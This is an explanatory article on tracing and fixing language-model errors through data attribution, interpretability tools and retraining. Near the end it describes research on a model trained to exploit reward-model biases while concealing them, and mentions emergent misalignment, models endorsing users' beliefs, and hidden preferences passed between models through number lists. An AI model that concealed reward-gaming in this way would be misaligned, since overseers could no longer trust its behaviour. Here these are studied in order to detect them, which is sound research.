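| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
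| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can pass between different models, but usually only weakly. Most of these models have 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Tang and colleagues also found part of the hidden signal. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's replies, then made new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the order. Pythia students trained on the new lists still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, while OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. So in Pythia, much of the signal is in how often the teacher uses each number, which a search for words about cats would not detect.

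These experiments studied preferences, not factual errors, so they don't show that a wrong belief would spread in the same way. But they give developers a reason to record which model wrote each training example. Training a model on text from a close relative comes close to the conditions in which the effect was strongest.

### How OpenAI traced its goblins

The same kind of reuse helped spread a habit of mentioning goblins through several of OpenAI's models, although this time the evidence was easy to see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause.

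After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics, including the words "goblin" and "gremlin", which a safety researcher had come across a few times. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time. Mentions of the creatures became even more frequent with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI began a second analysis.

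One possible explanation was that the model had picked up a fashion from the internet. In that case the word should have turned up fairly evenly across ChatGPT's responses. It did not. ChatGPT then had a setting that let users choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the difference in rate:

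(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Per response, the Nerdy setting produced about 78 times as many goblins as the rest of ChatGPT.

The system prompt for that setting told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. That might have explained this, but it did not easily explain why the habit grew from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the model's outputs from reinforcement learning with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". Both outputs in a comparison came from the same task, so the result could not simply reflect creature words being more common on tasks with high scores. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

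This comparison doesn't fully isolate the word's effect, because an answer with a goblin in it may be more playful in other ways. A stricter test would replace only the word "goblin" with a duller one and score the answer again, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on X-rays.

The reward alone also could not explain why goblins appeared when the Nerdy setting was off, because OpenAI had applied it only to outputs written under the Nerdy prompt. During training, goblin mentions without that prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it, whereas they should have stayed flat if the habit had remained tied to the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to outputs written without the prompt. Some other part of the training could have raised both. A training run with only this reward removed would have tested that directly, but OpenAI reports no such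 run.

Fine-tuning then reinforced the habit. Developers often reuse what a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for later fine-tuning. Some high-scoring outputs mentioned goblins, so a model fine-tuned on those outputs learned to mention goblins more often. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

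OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in the middle of March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without that setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans mentions of such creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

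Mentions of goblins are harmless and unusually easy to trace, because anyone can count how often a word appears. A confident tone could spread in the same way, since reward models tend to score confident replies higher, but it is much harder to measure.

### Estimating the influence of one example

Many errors have no distinctive word or setting to search for. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty, and a search of the training data for that year finds thousands of pages. Data attribution methods try to estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output, that is, how the output would have changed if the example had not been in the training data.

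Removing the example and retraining would answer the question directly, but nobody can do that for millions of examples. An influence function estimates the answer instead. The idea is to give every example an importance of 1, work out how the output would respond if the importance of one example fell very slightly, and assume that the response continues in a straight line until the importance reaches 0. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, give the standard formula:

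influence of example i = ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

- f is the quantity to explain, such as the model's loss on the wrong answer. The loss is the training penalty, which is low when the model finds the answer probable. The gradient ∇f holds one number per weight and shows how f would change if that weight changed slightly.
- ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training example i. Its gradient ∇ℓᵢ shows which weights the example pulls on, and how hard.
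- H is the Hessian, a table with a row and a column for every weight. It describes how steeply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where the loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the weights in place. Where it is nearly flat, one example can move them a long way. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, takes this into account.

Dividing the influence by the number of training examples gives the predicted change in f when example i is removed. If f is the loss on the wrong answer, a large positive influence means the wrong answer would become less probable without the example.

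A model with a single weight θ shows the arithmetic. Nine of its ten training examples have the value 2, and one has the faulty value 12. Its loss on an example with value y is (θ − y)²/2, so training sets θ to the average, 3. Let f be θ itself. Then ∇f is 1, H is 1, and the gradient for the faulty example is 3 − 12 = −9. The influence is 1 × 1 × (−9) = −9. Dividing by ten gives a predicted change of −0.9, so θ should fall from 3 to 2.1 without the faulty example. Retraining on the other nine examples gives 2. The estimate is slightly off because θ does not change linearly as the faulty example's weight in the loss is reduced to zero.

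### Making the calculation affordable

A language model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take 128 million terabytes, and the formula requires the Hessian's inverse. That inverse may not exist, because in a large network the weights can change in some directions without changing the loss. Researchers therefore replace H with a related table that never has negative curvature and add a small constant along its diagonal, which is called damping. Together these changes guarantee an inverse, but they also alter the estimate.

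The most common way to shrink the table is K-FAC. It ignores the connections between layers and approximates each layer's part of the table as the product of two much smaller tables, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with 34 million. EK-FAC uses the same structure but corrects the estimated curvature in each direction. TRAK, another widely used method, compresses the gradients with random projections. The simplest methods drop the Hessian and compare the two gradients directly.

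An engineer who expects to investigate many errors would like to compute the gradient of each training example once and keep it, but for an 8-billion-parameter model, each gradient takes up 16 gigabytes. Heo and colleagues keep only the directions that matter most for influence, and store one bit for each direction plus a few scaling factors. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this shrinks each gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes. The gradients for a million training examples then fit into 116 gigabytes, and at a quarter of a second per example, one high-end chip could process the examples in about three days.

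### Do the estimates predict retraining?

Researchers check an attribution method by removing training data and retraining. The standard score is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, they train a model on each of many random subsets of the training data and measure each model's loss on a test question. They also use the attribution method to predict these losses. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. It is 1 if the method ranks all the subsets correctly and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

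By this measure, the usual approximations are poor. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed a random 1% of a small image classifier's training images, and existing methods had an LDS of about 0.25. When they removed 1% of the fine-tuning data of Gemma 2B, a small language model, existing methods did no better than guessing. Their own method, MAGIC, scored 0.96 and 0.97 on these two tests. It works backwards through every step of the training run to compute exactly how a small change in each example's importance would have altered the final model, rather than approximating the Hessian.

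The comparison is slightly unfair to the older methods. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, so only the choice of data could change the result. MAGIC computes its estimate for that specific run, whereas the older methods aim to predict the average over many runs. But MAGIC's approach is more useful for diagnosing a confident error, because the engineer wants to explain the model that made the error, not an average of models that might have been trained.

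MAGIC's main drawback is that each question takes three to five times as much computation as training the model did. That was 15 minutes for the image classifier, and it may be acceptable for a short round of fine-tuning, but it is infeasible for pretraining a large model. MAGIC also requires a training procedure in which small changes in the data have smooth effects, which developers may have to arrange in advance. Its predictions become less accurate as more data is removed, because the straight-line assumption holds only for small changes.

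For large language models, even checking the estimates by retraining takes too much computation. Heo and colleagues retrained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and their compressed gradients predicted the results better than rival compression methods that used 16 times as much storage. For models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they could only test whether their rankings agreed with those of EK-FAC. On GPT-2, methods that agreed more closely with EK-FAC also predicted retraining better, so agreement is a reasonable substitute, but it can't reveal errors that EK-FAC itself makes on large models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the data.

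### When the true source is known

Researchers can also test attribution by planting made-up facts in the training data, so that only the documents stating a fact could have taught it to the model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on such facts, for example that an invented function always returns a certain invented value. They then asked about the fact in a new format and measured recall, the share of the documents stating it that an attribution method ranked at the top.

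When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents instead of one, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the question reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. Real training data also repeats popular claims across many pages and contains much unrelated text that resembles any given question. BM25, a search method that only matches words, did well throughout, helped by the unusual names in the made-up facts.

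The cause of the failure matters especially for confident errors. The gradient of the usual training loss, −log p, contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the word. When p is 99%, this factor cuts the word's weight to 1% of what it would otherwise be. So when a model has thoroughly learned a false claim, the words that state it may contribute very little to the score, and averaging over the whole document reduces their contribution further.

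Yu and colleagues removed the factor by replacing the loss with −log(p/(1 − p)), and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, a simple method that compares gradients had a recall of 0.01. The new loss alone raised recall to 0.35, token selection alone raised it to 0.30, and the two together raised it to 1.00. The documents were synthetic and the facts very simple, so real data will be harder. But the new loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, where every method they tested got better results from removing data and retraining, by a factor of up to 4.9.

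*DATE-LM* (2025) tests a situation closer to that of an engineer trying to explain a wrong answer. The researchers planted false facts by changing names in the training data, for example from Italy to Canada. For each subject, they removed the ten examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model and counted how often it still gave the false answer. Removing the examples chosen by attribution methods reduced the false answers more than removing those chosen by simpler baselines. This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' tests, where word matching did well, but the two benchmarks differ in several ways. Which kind of method works better seems to depend on how the facts are worded and how often they are repeated.

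Most methods estimate the effect of removing a group of documents by adding up the scores of its members. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that this counts near-duplicates too heavily. The ten highest-ranked documents may be copies of the same page, while a different source of the error ranks lower.

An engineer should therefore use the rankings to choose what to test. A simple text search for the false claim is a sensible first step because it takes little compute. Attribution scores can add documents that contribute to the error but use different wording. The engineer then removes the candidates and their near-duplicates and retrains. This means repeating only the fine-tuning, or using a smaller model if the suspicious documents come from pretraining. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples to remove from, because the model keeps writing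 new ones, so comparing rewards as OpenAI did is more practical.

The retraining needs a control because a new random seed can change a model's behaviour even when the data stays the same. The error may therefore vanish for reasons unrelated to the removed documents. As a control, the engineer can train several copies without the candidate documents and several others without an equal number of randomly chosen ones. If the error disappears about as often in both groups, the candidates were probably not its cause.

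## Tracing an error inside the network

Removing documents from the training data and retraining can show that those documents caused an error, but outsiders rarely have the data, and the result doesn't show how the finished network arrives at the wrong answer. Anyone with the weights can study that directly by looking at the activations while the network makes the mistake. Asking the model is no substitute, because its written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer.

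Interpretability is the study of a network's internal workings. To debug an error this way, an engineer looks for activations that accompany it, guesses which of them produce it, changes those, and checks whether the answer changes too. The last step matters most because many activations accompany an error without contributing to it. DeGrave and colleagues tested inputs in the same way when they noticed the markers on X-rays and then swapped them.

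### Reading the layers in between

A language model is a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a small OpenAI model from 2019 on which researchers still try out many of these methods, has 48. For each token of the text, the network keeps a long list of numbers, h, and every layer adds to it:

h after layer l = h after layer l−1 + attention + MLP

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of units, called neurons, that processes one token at a time. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list of numbers into a score for every possible next token.

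The logit lens does this conversion early. Hugging Face's *J-Space* gives the formula:

LogitLens(h) = W · norm(h)

Here "norm" rescales the list, and W is the network's own table for turning it into scores. The result is the prediction the network would make if the remaining layers added nothing. For example, a model might be asked, "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so a high score for it in a middle layer would suggest that the model identifies the animal before working out the number of legs.

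In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced how GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in". The first sign of South Africa came at layer 39, where "Cape", probably the start of "Cape Town", was the eighth most likely token. Three layers later, "South" was the most likely.

For a wrong answer, the engineer would check whether the right answer ranks first in some middle layer and then drops. If it does, the model probably has the fact but fails to use it. If the right answer never appears, the check is less informative, because early layers may represent information in a form that the final conversion can't read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises work that introduced a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, which is meant to correct for this difference. Results outside Anthropic are mixed so far. The main findings held up on a Qwen model with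 27 billion parameters, but on two small GPT-2 models the plain logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at almost every layer.

### Activation patching

A lens only observes. To test whether an activation matters, an engineer can copy it from one run of the network into another, which is called activation patching. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version of this called causal tracing to find out where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works like this:

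1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every activation and note the probability of "Seattle".
2. **Corrupted run.** They run the same prompt again, but add random noise to the numbers that represent the words "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise is about three times as large as the normal variation in these numbers. The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
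3. **Restored run.** They repeat the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer they put back the saved list of numbers from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual, and the researchers note the probability again.
4. They repeat step 3 for every token and every layer.

Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

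Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 35% in one of the restored runs. The total effect is 50 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25, so restoring this one list of numbers recovers half of the probability lost to the noise.

Over 1,000 facts, the average total effect was 18.6 points. Restoring a single list at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. Surprisingly, this list belonged to the last token of the subject ("Needle"), well before the end of the prompt. At the same token, restoring only what an MLP had added recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues also repeated the test with the MLPs held at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, so those layers seem to work through the MLPs above them. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up what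 the model has learned about the subject, and that attention later copies it to the end of the sentence.

All of these were facts that the model got right. To trace an error, the engineer needs two similar prompts, one that produces the right answer and one that produces a wrong one. Simhi and colleagues' questions would be suitable, since models answered them correctly when the questions were asked alone but got some wrong when they followed a child's request for help. The engineer copies activations from the successful run into the failing one, one location at a time, and looks for locations where this sharply raises the right answer's probability. The engineer also copies activations from an unrelated prompt as a control, because any disturbance might change the model's wrong answer.

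The locations are less stable than the averages suggest. Benz and colleagues traced "Paris" with three different sentences about the Eiffel Tower and got layers 16, 12 and 20. For the Space Needle, rewording the sentence moved the location of "Seattle" from layer 18 to layer 14, although the logit lens already showed "Seattle" among the ten most likely tokens at layer 2 or 3. These are a few hand-picked examples, but *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also reports that many individual facts don't show the pattern that Meng and colleagues described.

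A more basic reason for caution is that we should expect some recovery at the subject's last token wherever the fact is stored, because the noise removes the subject's identity and restoring the list there brings it back. Causal tracing is good evidence that information passes through a place, but weaker evidence that the network stores it there. Whether knowing the location helps with editing the fact is a separate question.

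### Breaking activations into features

Patching can show that a list of numbers matters without showing what the numbers mean. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

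A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a small separate network, trained on a model's activations, that rewrites each list of activations a as a much longer list f and then rebuilds a from it:

f = max(0, Wₑa + b)

â = W_d f + c

Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises every nonzero entry of f, so only a few entries are active for any given token. Each entry is a feature, which OpenAI's researchers call a latent, and has a direction, the pattern it adds to the reconstructed activations. Training does not name the features, so people or language models label them afterwards by reading the texts on which each is most active.

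A feature's label is a guess, so researchers test it by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. OpenAI used steering to investigate emergent misalignment. It compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, then steered with each of the features that had changed most. It found one that corresponds to a misaligned persona, which fits the idea that the model had shifted towards a bad character.

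The latents that change most don't necessarily cause the behaviour, and the comparison also requires two versions of the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a method that needs only the faulty one. Ideally they would set each latent to its average value in turn and measure how much less probable the bad answer becomes. With about two million latents, that takes too many runs, so they estimate the effect from the gradient:

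δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activations at one token of the prompt, ā is their average over many other prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer, taken here with respect to the activations instead of the weights. Suppose g · d is −0.5, so strengthening the latent makes the bad answer more probable, and the latent's value is 3 while its average is 1. Then δ = 0.5 × 2 = 1, so setting the latent back to its average would raise the loss by about 1 and cut the answer's probability to roughly 37% of what it was. A latent that could promote the answer but is at its average level scores zero.

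The researchers sampled a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and averaged the difference between the two scores over many such pairs. They tried this on one model that had become broadly misaligned after being trained on inaccurate health information (35 pairs), and on another that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have (148 pairs), which is close to a confident error. They steered each model with the 100 highest-scoring latents and had GPT-5 grade the results. These 100 included more latents that changed the behaviour than the 100 selected by the older method.

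The same latent ranked first in both cases. It is most active on heated political commentary, and the tokens it promotes include "outrage" and "screaming". Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, which shows that it can produce both faults. Testing what actually produced them requires suppressing latents in the faulty model, and many of the top 100 did reduce the bad behaviour when suppressed. Two user complaints that look unrelated from the answers alone may therefore have a common cause.

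### How a familiar name switches off "I can't answer"

A list of features still doesn't show how one leads to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They first trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, built from 30 million features. For each prompt, they ran the replacement with the original model's attention patterns and added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the replacement and the original. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and drew the results as a diagram called an attribution graph. The graph was hard to read even after they removed the minor connections, so they grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

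For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating ones for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

The study of hallucination began with two questions about sport. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it had no record of such a person. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The graph for Batkin contained a group of "can't answer" features, with direct connections from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names further strengthened this group. In the graph for Jordan, features for known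 people and known answers suppressed it, which allowed Haiku to answer "Basketball".

The researchers then turned up the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, and the model stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

When the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it replied that it could not name one with confidence. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features,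 and with enough suppression the model declined to answer. The model probably recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off the default, even though it could not recall a paper he had written.

This diagnosis is useful because it shows that the fault affects any person who is well known for something other than what the user asks about. Teaching the model Karpathy's list of publications, the obvious repair, would fix only one name. The diagnosis also fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that detectors have trouble with errors about popular subjects.

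The evidence comes from only four names, and only Karpathy's produced a hallucination without interference. Turning up the "unfamiliar name" features failed to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the changes generally had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. It is unknown how many of Haiku's made-up citations have the same cause as the one about Karpathy.

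A graph is also only as accurate as the replacement it is built from. The interpretability company Goodfire built its own replacements in a replication, and the best one predicted the same next token as the original model 59% of the time. Error nodes stand in for the computation the replacement misses, but nobody can interpret them. The graphs don't explain why attention moved information from one word to another either, because they take the attention patterns as given.

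The best reply to these objections is that the final tests use the original model, where predictions from a mistaken graph should fail. But some of these tests are stricter than others. Lindsey and colleagues point out that their method of intervening automatically produces some agreement between a graph and the measured changes in other features. They put most trust in changes to the model's output.

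### Why 9.11 came out larger than 9.8

The research lab Transluce traced a simpler error that many chatbots made in 2024. When asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, Llama 3.1 8B picked 9.11. Transluce studied single neurons instead of features. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had used a language model to write a description of every neuron in this version of Llama, so an investigator could look up what the active neurons usually respond to.

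When the model wrongly judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.8, some of the active neurons were associated with Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. Both associations would explain the mistake, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8. When the researchers suppressed these neurons, the model ranked the two numbers correctly.

Suppressing the neurons may have corrected this one answer only by making the model favour the number with fewer digits. An engineer can check this with pairs such as 9.8 and 9.91, where the longer number is larger whether it is read as a decimal or as a verse. If the model now gets these pairs wrong, the suppression replaced one bias with another. The engineer should also swap the order of the numbers, try many other pairs, and suppress an equal number of randomly chosen neurons for comparison.

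The descriptions add some uncertainty. Choi and colleagues report that, by automated measures, the descriptions are about as good as a human expert's. But each one covers only the texts that activate a neuron most, and most neurons respond to several things. A neuron labelled "Bible verses" may matter here simply because it also responds to any two numbers with a separator between them.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

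It would be more convenient if all hallucinations involved the same few neurons. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for such neurons in six open models. For each model, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that it answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it got wrong ten times out of ten without ever declining. They then measured each neuron's contribution at the tokens that contain the answer:

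contribution of neuron j = size of what neuron j adds / size of what its whole MLP adds

They used these contributions to train an error probe, with a penalty on every non-zero weight so that it would use very few neurons. In Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, it used about one neuron in 100,000. On new trivia questions, half of which the model had answered wrongly, this probe was right 81% of the time, compared with 61% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. It also worked on biomedical questions and, in most models, on questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". In Llama 3.1 8B, however, its accuracy on the invented things was 43%, which is worse than chance.

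Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, to follow misleading text in the prompt, to give up a correct answer when the user objected, and to help with harmful requests. The researchers concluded that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that making up an answer is one way to comply. Probes trained on the finished chat models also worked on the pretrained versions, which suggests that the neurons acquire this role in pretraining.

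None of those four behaviours is the same as giving wrong answers to factual questions. Two later studies switched the neurons off and counted right and wrong answers. If the neurons cause hallucination, accuracy should go up, or at least the model should make fewer errors:

| Study | Model and questions | Result of switching the neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Three models, six subjects | Wrong answers up 0.2 points, within chance |
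| Cavus and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, trivia | Accuracy down from 49.6% to 47.2% (random neurons: 48.2%) |
| Cavus and colleagues | MedGemma 4B, biomedical | Accuracy down from 48.6% to 47.7% (random neurons: 50.4%) |

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, conclude that the neurons can indicate hallucination but can't be used to control it. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, count their small effects as support for a causal role because they are statistically significant. That is fair, but the effects are in the wrong direction for reducing errors. Gao and colleagues had already warned that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination.

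Cavus and colleagues also found a likely reason the effects are so small. Of the 22 neurons they identified in Gemma on three sets of questions, 19 had a close substitute, meaning another neuron whose activity correlated with theirs at above 0.7. When several neurons carry the same signal, training a probe with a penalty for using many neurons selects one of them more or less arbitrarily. Retraining the probe on resampled data selected a partly different set each time. Switching off a selected neuron leaves its substitutes active, so they can still carry the signal.

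The studies' results seem to conflict on whether the neurons work as detectors on new subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi's probes had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the subject they were trained on and 0.56 on others, while Gao and colleagues' probes carried over from trivia to biomedicine. This is probably because the tasks differed. Gao and colleagues used only short factual questions, while Vaddi and Vaddi included judging the tone of financial news and spotting security flaws in code, where a wrong answer is an error but hardly a hallucination. Cavus and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so their probes, which reached an AUROC of 0.97 on biomedical questions, may partly detect that the model is declining to answer.

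### Explanations that look right

People tend to accept an explanation that looks sensible, but a method can produce one without using anything the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this for saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the map after each step. If a map explains what the network has learned, this should change it beyond recognition.

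Maps based on plain gradients did change. Those from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, hardly changed, even when no trained weights were left. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any learning. A picture of a bird with its outline highlighted is therefore weak evidence that the network recognises birds, because this method would produce much the same picture for a network that recognises nothing.

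In another test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise them. Several methods still highlighted the handwritten digit in the image, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the maps for genuine explanations.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result of this check depends partly on the task. If an image contains only one object, almost any map will highlight it. The paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps looked clearly different from those it produced for a random network. The paper still accepts that a method is useless for debugging if its maps don't depend on the model. An engineer can run the check on any explanation method, including newer ones for language models, by applying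 the method to a copy of the model with random weights.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes did better than sparse autoencoders on tasks such as detecting harmful intent in a user's message. A probe is therefore the better choice when an engineer already knows which property to look for and has labelled examples. The usual reply is that sparse autoencoders are for cases where nobody knows what to look for. For example, Dupre la Tour and Mossing had no reason to train a probe for heated political commentary before their method identified it.

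### Searching for planted faults

A fair test of a debugging method is to plant a fault and see whether someone who doesn't know about it can find it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in image classifiers. For example, they put a hospital's tag on every hand X-ray of a child before puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age from the images. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned a shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as faulty only if it switched to the class linked to the shortcut more than 85% of the time.

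When the researchers knew the shortcut and applied the explanation methods to images that contained it, the methods could reveal the tag and the stripes but did poorly with the blur. On ordinary images, the explanations for faulty and healthy networks were too similar to tell the networks apart reliably. Some saliency methods also pointed to a shortcut in healthy networks that did not use it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw explanations and others saw only the classifier's predictions. None of the explanation methods helped people who had not been told about possible shortcuts. Even among those who had been told, only one method helped, and only for visible shortcuts. That method measures how much the network depends on a concept the user names in advance.

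*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes another way to measure how far explanations of faulty and healthy networks differ, and concludes that some methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. But this result is about the information in the explanations, which people may still fail to notice, as most of the 200 participants seem to have done.

Attribution graphs have worked better on a deliberately planted fault, though this was an easier case. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Haiku trained on invented documents about supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on some of these biases without revealing that it was doing so. The researchers found a feature representing the biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of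 the same 100 texts without the chat format.

Suppressing this feature and a few related ones reduced the planted behaviour. The probability that the model would follow a poem by starting a second one about the task fell from 48% to 12%. After a question about law schools, it advised the user to call the emergency number in 6% of samples, down from 42%. But when the model recommended chocolate for soup, most of the influence came from ordinary cooking features, because training had also built a direct route from recipes to chocolate. A fault can take several routes through a network, and the one with the most revealing label may not have the most influence.

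In this case, the investigators knew what had been planted. Nusrat and Nusrat's test with the hospital screening networks was stricter because the language model that read the weights had no information about which rule was broken, or whether any was. The model did much worse on hidden triggers and on networks with no broken rule than on simple flaws.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant them by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples, which often leaves a trace in its activations even on random, unrelated text. Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's can reveal the subject of the training. A misconception absorbed in pretraining, along with millions of true statements, leaves no such trace, and researchers have no earlier version of the model without the misconception to compare against.

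## Fixing an error with instructions, outside sources or further training

An engineer can often stop an error without knowing where in the network it arises. One sentence added to the system prompt may be enough, and that takes minutes. Other fixes take longer and change more of the system's behaviour. The times in this table are rough:

| Fix | Time | What it reaches | How to undo it | Suits | How it fails |
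|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System instruction | Minutes | Chats with that system prompt | Delete the text | A habit the model can drop when told to | The model ignores it or overdoes it |
| Output filter | Hours | Answers that match a rule or detector | Switch it off | Errors that are easy to recognise | Blocks right answers, misses rewordings |
| Retrieval | Days | Questions the documents cover | Remove the documents | Missing or outdated facts | Finds the wrong text, or the model misreads the right one |
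| Fine-tuning | Hours to days | Potentially every answer | Restore the old weights | Failed recall, guessing | Causes regressions elsewhere |
| Changed reward | Weeks | Potentially every answer | Restore the old weights | Behaviour that the old reward favoured | The new reward favours another fault |
| Full retrain | Months | Every answer | Go back to the old model | Bad pretraining data | Brings new faults, or the old one returns |

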